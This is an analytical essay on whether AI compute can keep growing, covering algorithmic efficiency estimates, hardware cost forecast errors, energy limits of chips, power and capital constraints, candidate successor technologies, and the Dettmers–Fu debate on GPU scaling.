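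Epoch AI updates the score on a different scale, where GPT-4 has about 126 points and GPT-5 has 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, with 166. Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering. Extending the formula above to Astra gives tasks of roughly 40 hours, far beyond the range in which Ho and colleagues could check the formula.

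People still learn more from little experience than machines do, as the figures for Go and language show, and they are still better at physical work. In 2008 Buttazzo expected machines to spread quickly into driving, live translation, house cleaning and surgery. Software now translates speech well, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but people still do nearly all household cleaning other than floors.

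Moravec had predicted roughly this order. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Conversation is the surprising exception. He would have placed it near the top, but computers could hold a conversation long before they could tidy a kitchen.

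### What better algorithms add

Better software lets the same hardware do more, so the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly with a simple model:

C = k ln F + b,

where C is the capability score, F the training compute, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of the algorithms and data. They measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The training compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

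Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms are very uncertain. Using one Llama family at a time gives 4-, 5- or 20-fold a year, with statistical margins from 1-fold, which would mean no progress, to 50-fold. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the highest scores, the central estimate is 9-fold a year.

Other methods also give different rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold improvement per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running open models instead of the cost of training, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and gets about 3-fold per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models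 that reached each level with the least compute and gets 16- to 60-fold per year.

To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a developer's fixed budget buys only a thousandth of the computing needed for some ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how long the developer has to wait if that growth continues.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to wait |
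|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| 2.7-fold | 4.9 |
| 6-fold | 3.1 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 |

Even the lowest of the central estimates cuts the wait by more than two-thirds, so a forecast based on hardware alone would give a date that is far too late. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold in hardware, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in algorithms to get about 11-fold yearly growth in "effective compute". Better hardware accounts for only a sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

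Compute can be an unreliable guide to when AI will reach a given level of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4.5 in Ho and colleagues' ranking, but it took less computation to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. That comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall.

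Still, there is good evidence that the most advanced systems improved largely because computing grew. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released up to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In their results, a model scoring 50% would score about 69% with ten times more compute. They attribute 80 to 90% of the leading models' performance to compute. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2, the best early model in their data, to GPT-4.5, the best late one, while algorithms shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5.

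The 5,000-fold increase looks too high. Llama 2 used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed 4 × 10²⁷, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. But even if the increase was only 600-fold, compute would account for about three-quarters of the combined gain. Anson Ho, first author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, puts more weight on software. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli informally estimates that software supplies about half of progress.

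These results can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Better algorithms greatly reduce the compute needed to repeat what a leading model has already done. Mertens and colleagues found that, among large developers, the compute needed for a modest score had fallen 50-fold since January 2023. But doing something for the first time has usually taken a bigger training run.

The gains from algorithms may also depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time, and together these made less than a tenfold difference. The big gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold in their smaller tests to 29-fold in larger ones, and they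 extrapolate to 77-fold at the scale of 2017. The transformer and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data together explain 88% of the improvement they could account for. Their models were tiny, so much of this rests on extrapolation.

If they are right, a researcher limited to 2012 computers would have gained little from the transformer, much as Moravec would have expected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they had large machines. Under either explanation, faster and larger computers shaped AI progress. But none of these studies uses an estimate of the brain's computing power to explain that progress, and nothing in their data changes when a machine reaches such an estimate.

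## Whether the growth can continue

A forecast of an industry's costs ten years ahead can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, even when the industry carries on much as before. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured these errors. They collected the yearly costs of 66 products, from milk to transistors, and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. For each past year, they forecast the later costs using only earlier ones, then compared the resulting forecasts, more than 6,000 in all, with the actual costs.

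Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock.

In the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms, a bad year makes no difference to later ones because the cost returns to the line. In a random walk the setback is permanent, and later shocks add to it. If K is the typical size of a shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the data, then

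expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m), approximately.

The τ term comes from accumulating shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average growth rate, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. It is therefore the larger term in a ten-year projection from the six years of data on AI supercomputers.

Real errors were larger than this formula gives, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a correlation parameter θ, which they set at 0.63 to match the errors they saw:

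expected squared error = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

The natural logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year, so the central forecast after ten years is e^5.0, or about 150 times as many transistors per dollar. With K at 0.24 and 37 yearly changes in the data, the expected squared error of a ten-year forecast is 22.9 × 0.24², or 1.32, and its square root is 1.15. About two-thirds of outcomes should therefore fall within a factor of e^1.15 (3.2) of the central forecast, and 95% within a factor of 10.

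The next table applies the formula to other hardware. The last row uses the best-value graphics cards of 2008 to 2022. The K for these cards comes from Farmer and Lafond's finding that, across technologies, costs that fall faster also fluctuate more.

| Units bought per dollar after ten years | Central forecast | Two-thirds of outcomes | 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 150-fold | 47 to 470 | 15 to 1,500 |
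| DRAM | 90-fold | 14 to 560 | 2 to 3,500 |
| Hard disks | 330-fold | 62 to 1,800 | 12 to 9,400 |
| Graphics cards | 27-fold | 6 to 120 | 1.4 to 540 |

The last row gives about a one-in-twenty chance that a fixed budget will buy 300 times as much computing in 2036 as in 2026. The band also includes almost no progress.

Only two of the 66 products got cheaper by 300-fold or more per decade. They were hard disks, with 20 years of data, and DNA sequencing, with 13.

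These bands may still be too narrow. Over sixteen years, the DRAM row would give a central forecast of 1,300-fold improvement and a 95% range that starts at about 9-fold, but a gigabyte of DRAM became only two to four times cheaper between 2010 and 2026. There is a severe shortage in 2026, but a forecaster in 2010 could not have ruled that out. Farmer and Lafond also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years. Most predictions of brain parity looked further ahead than that.

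### Whether time or production drives the fall in cost

Under Moore's law, cost depends on the date. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls with experience, by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and four other laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

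The laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls at rate a and production grows at rate g, cost is proportional to production raised to the power −a/g. Nagy and colleagues confirmed this relation across their data.

The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law matters if the AI boom ends. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar about 1.49-fold, so a/g is ln 1.49 / ln 2.5, or 0.44. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost of computing by 26%. If production growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, computing per dollar would eventually grow only about 6-fold per decade under Wright's law, compared with 54-fold under Moore's law. Three years of data can't establish which law is right, but extrapolations of price-performance may hold only if sales keep more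 than doubling every year.

### How much energy an operation needs

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Switching a logic gate in today's chips takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times as much.

Ordinary chips can't use most of that room. A bit at the minimum energy would flip at random from heat, so reliable storage takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more. One arithmetic operation also switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the lowest energy that all this could take:

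energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

They gave each quantity a range for an ideal future chip doing 4-bit arithmetic. The middle values below are midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
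| Capacitance per metre of wire, farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length of each wire, nanometres | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

The low figure of 30 switches comes from a bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at any one time. Real chips also need control circuits, and the H100 seems to use about ten times as many transistors per operation as the bare minimum.

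With the middle values, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times, and their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower than the figure from the middle values because whichever part happens to use more energy in a draw makes up most of the total. Since 16-bit arithmetic takes about 16 times as much energy as 4-bit, they lowered the estimate to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

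The GB300 has since used up a little of this room, leaving about a 160-fold improvement in 16-bit arithmetic. That would take 28 years at the rate since the V100, about 6-fold per decade, or nine years at 300-fold per decade.

The estimate leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory, which could be a large part of what a brain simulation uses. Ho and colleagues wanted an upper limit on efficiency, so they counted only wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. Reading a single bit from DRAM takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules today, over 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. If a simulation had to fetch one byte for each of 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second, memory access alone would use 40 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

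Other kinds of chips could pass the limit. Ordinary chips lose energy as heat each time they discharge a transistor, but a reversible chip would recover most of that energy by moving the charge slowly. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible chips, optical components, and chips that compute inside their memory from their analysis.

Even without any physical barrier, the cost of electricity limits how much computing a fixed budget can buy. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the chip became 300 times cheaper but no more energy-efficient, the total would fall from $33,000 to $3,100, only an 11-fold improvement.

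### Researchers, power stations and money

Each doubling of chip density takes more research than the one before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how many researchers chip companies could pay for by dividing their research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep density doubling every two years. Output per researcher fell by roughly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

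On that trend, the industry would have to double its research effort each decade to keep the old pace. Revenue from AI could pay for that for some time. But density gains have shrunk to about 15 or 20% per generation even with record research budgets, so keeping the pace is probably harder now than the estimate suggests.

Electricity supply limits the largest machines sooner than chip physics does. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a network of American data centers working on one training run could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. This would support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 40 to 4,000 times the amount used to train Grok 4. A company could get more power if it planned three to five years ahead and paid for new power stations.

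The power use of the largest site has been doubling about once a year. Starting from Colossus 2's 946 megawatts, ten more doublings would take one site to 970 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. That won't happen, though two or three more doublings might.

Money would run out at about the same time. The hardware cost of leading AI machines grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. If the industry's capital investment of nearly $1 trillion a year grew that fast, it would exceed the world's annual output, about $120 trillion, within eight years. Investment growth would have to slow well before then, and growth in the largest machines would fall towards the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

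### Whether a new technology will take over

Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that silicon chips would reach their limits, but argued that this wouldn't stop the growth of computing. By his count, chips were the fifth technology to sustain the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a new one took over as the old one flattened. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves fit the history of many technologies, and a series of them can look like one long exponential.

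Computing has switched to new technologies before. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer of 1944, did about three additions per second. A year later ENIAC did 5,000 with vacuum tubes, which have no moving parts. But ENIAC needed about 18,000 tubes, and they were bulky, hot and prone to failure. Transistors solved those problems, and the integrated circuit then removed the need to wire transistors together by hand.

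Four handovers are a small sample, and some of them are weak evidence for the argument. Nordhaus found almost no fall in the cost of computing before the 1940s, so the move from mechanical calculators to relays didn't continue a rapid trend. The integrated circuit was a new way to manufacture transistors rather than a replacement for them.

In the successful cases, the successor was also ready early. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947 and were selling computers built from it by the late 1950s. The first integrated circuits date from 1958 and 1959, and computers used them within a decade. By contrast, clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, and the computing a dollar buys has grown much more slowly since. In those twenty years, no successor to the silicon transistor has appeared. Graphics processors made up for part of the slowdown, but they use the same transistors in a different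 arrangement. Kurzweil's argument has therefore failed its first test since he made it.

Several candidate technologies could still succeed later. Three-dimensional chips are the closest to ordinary manufacturing, but processors are harder to build in layers than flash storage because only a few flash cells are active at any moment. A processor with ten busy layers would have to release ten times as much heat through the same surface, unless each layer used less power.

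Light already carries data between computers, and in 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with optical connections built in. Doing arithmetic with light is much less advanced. In April 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor could run ordinary neural networks, performing 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is roughly 0.8 trillion operations per joule, about the same as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and less than half the GB300's figure. Optical parts are also hard to shrink, because the light they use has a wavelength of over 1,000 nanometres, while transistors sit less than 100 nanometres apart.

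Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by sending spikes between simulated neurons and doing little work when no neurons fire. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 of these chips, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses up to 2,600 watts. Reaching 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 such machines and 2 megawatts. These machines could use much less energy than graphics processors running a similar network, but Intel makes their chips from ordinary silicon transistors, so they depend on the same manufacturing progress as graphics processors.

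Quantum computers can't take over general computing in anything like their present form. They offer large speedups for certain problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking some codes, but neural networks mostly need huge numbers of simple multiplications. In 2025 IBM set a goal of building a machine by 2029 that could run 100 million operations on 200 error-corrected quantum bits. A GB300 does 150 million times that many 4-bit operations in one second. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, but a quantum operation would have to be vastly more useful than a 4-bit one to make up the difference.

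Some of these technologies may become important, especially in combination. But none is ready to sustain 300-fold growth from 2026 to 2036, and there would be little time in that decade to build an industry around a technology still in the laboratory in 2026.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips have stopped improving

In December 2025 Dettmers returned to the subject in an essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do whatever people can. He argued that graphics processors "will no longer improve meaningfully" and that this would soon affect AI.

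His physical argument is about the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed. He holds that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. He points to the memories inside a processor, which all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data is further away.

According to Dettmers, performance per dollar peaked around 2018. After that, improvements came from features that chipmakers can add only once, such as matrix circuits, faster memory and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He thought 4 bits was about the limit, and that shorter formats would trade speed against memory. He expected better connections between the chips in a rack to help until 2026 or 2027.

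He also argued that steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, developers could make steady progress with roughly steady spending. Without that improvement, their spending must grow exponentially, so he thought scaling could continue for one or two more years.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Fu argued that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often reaches less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the lost speed. He added that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of clusters with 100,000 or more of the latest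 ones.

Dettmers and Fu are partly addressing different questions. Going from 20% of peak to 100% would be a fivefold gain, equal to less than three years of growth at 300-fold per decade. No large program reaches 100%, and nobody could repeat the gain. Fu's figures show that AI can keep improving for a while on existing chips, but not that the chips themselves will keep improving. Together AI has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells computing that it has made more efficient.

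Dettmers is right about the one-off features, which account for most of the gain in speed since 2016. His claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 goes too far. The V100 already had matrix circuits and cost about $10,000. A GB300 does 20 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100 for about 3.2 times the price after inflation. That is a sixfold gain per dollar in eight years, or 10-fold per decade, with no change in number format.

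The next generation, Rubin, was also a large improvement, over three times as fast as the GB300 in 4-bit arithmetic by Nvidia's figures. A buyer gains less than that if Rubin costs more and uses more power, and one generation can't show that the trend will last. But the result counts against Dettmers's claim that the last significant improvement had already happened. In 2015 he also underestimated how well engineers would get around slow data movement, so his new dates deserve some caution.

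Dettmers and Fu debated the question on a January 2026 podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and moved closer to agreeing that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Neither position supports 300-fold growth per decade in computing per dollar. Dettmers expects almost no growth, and the unused speed Fu points to would run out within a few years at that pace.

### What 300-fold growth by 2036 would take

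To hold 300 times as many transistors in 2036 as one of Rubin's two pieces of silicon does in 2026, a single piece would need to fit 50 trillion into at most 858 square millimetres. In a single layer, each transistor and its share of the wiring would have a square 4 nanometres on a side, compared with about 70 today. That is about eight repeats of the silicon crystal, which repeats every half a nanometre. If density within a layer doubles over the decade, as current plans suggest, manufacturers would need to stack about 150 layers to reach 50 trillion.

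Speed is slightly easier to increase, because designers can use transistors better as well as add more. A chip 300 times as fast as a GB300 would perform 4.5 × 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per second. To do that on the GB300's 1,400 watts, it would need to reach about two-thirds of the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. The table below shows the power it would use if efficiency grew more slowly, and the power of a site 300 times as fast as Colossus 2.

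| Growth in efficiency per decade | One chip, 300 times a GB300 | One site, 300 times Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 kW | 284 GW |
| 6-fold (Nvidia chips since 2017) | 70 kW | 47 GW |
| 19-fold (leading AI machines, 2019–2025) | 22 kW | 15 GW |
| 36-fold (Nvidia chips since 2016) | 12 kW | 8 GW |
| 300-fold | 1.4 kW | 0.95 GW |

Nobody knows how to remove 22 kilowatts of heat from a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp. The system around Cerebras's chip draws about that much power, but that chip takes up a whole wafer, so its heat is spread over a much larger area.

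For computing power per dollar to grow 300-fold by 2036, the computing power of a $42,000 GB300 would have to cost $140. Even with sixfold better energy efficiency, the electricity to run it for a year would cost about $170, more than the hardware. The GB300's 288 gigabytes of memory would cost about $7,000 at the low end of the prices forecast for 2027. If the price of memory then halves over a decade, that much memory will still cost 25 times the $140 budget. A chip could have less memory relative to its speed, as newer chips already do, but a chip with a twenty-fifth as much would be useless for most large neural networks and for simulating a brain.

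Only the largest of the three sites has a realistic chance, because its owner can spend more. At 15 GW it would need the output of about fifteen large nuclear reactors, and at 47 GW it would slightly exceed the most that Epoch AI thought a whole American network could draw by 2030. The owner would have ten years to build the power stations.

The chips in Colossus 2 would cost about $25 billion at GB300 prices. If computing per dollar grows 27-fold over the decade, the chips for a site 300 times as fast would cost about $280 billion, 11 times as much. That is less than a third of what the industry now invests in a year. Spending on the largest site would have to grow 27% a year, far more slowly than it has since 2019. A buyer with the same budget as in 2026 would get only 27 times as much computing.
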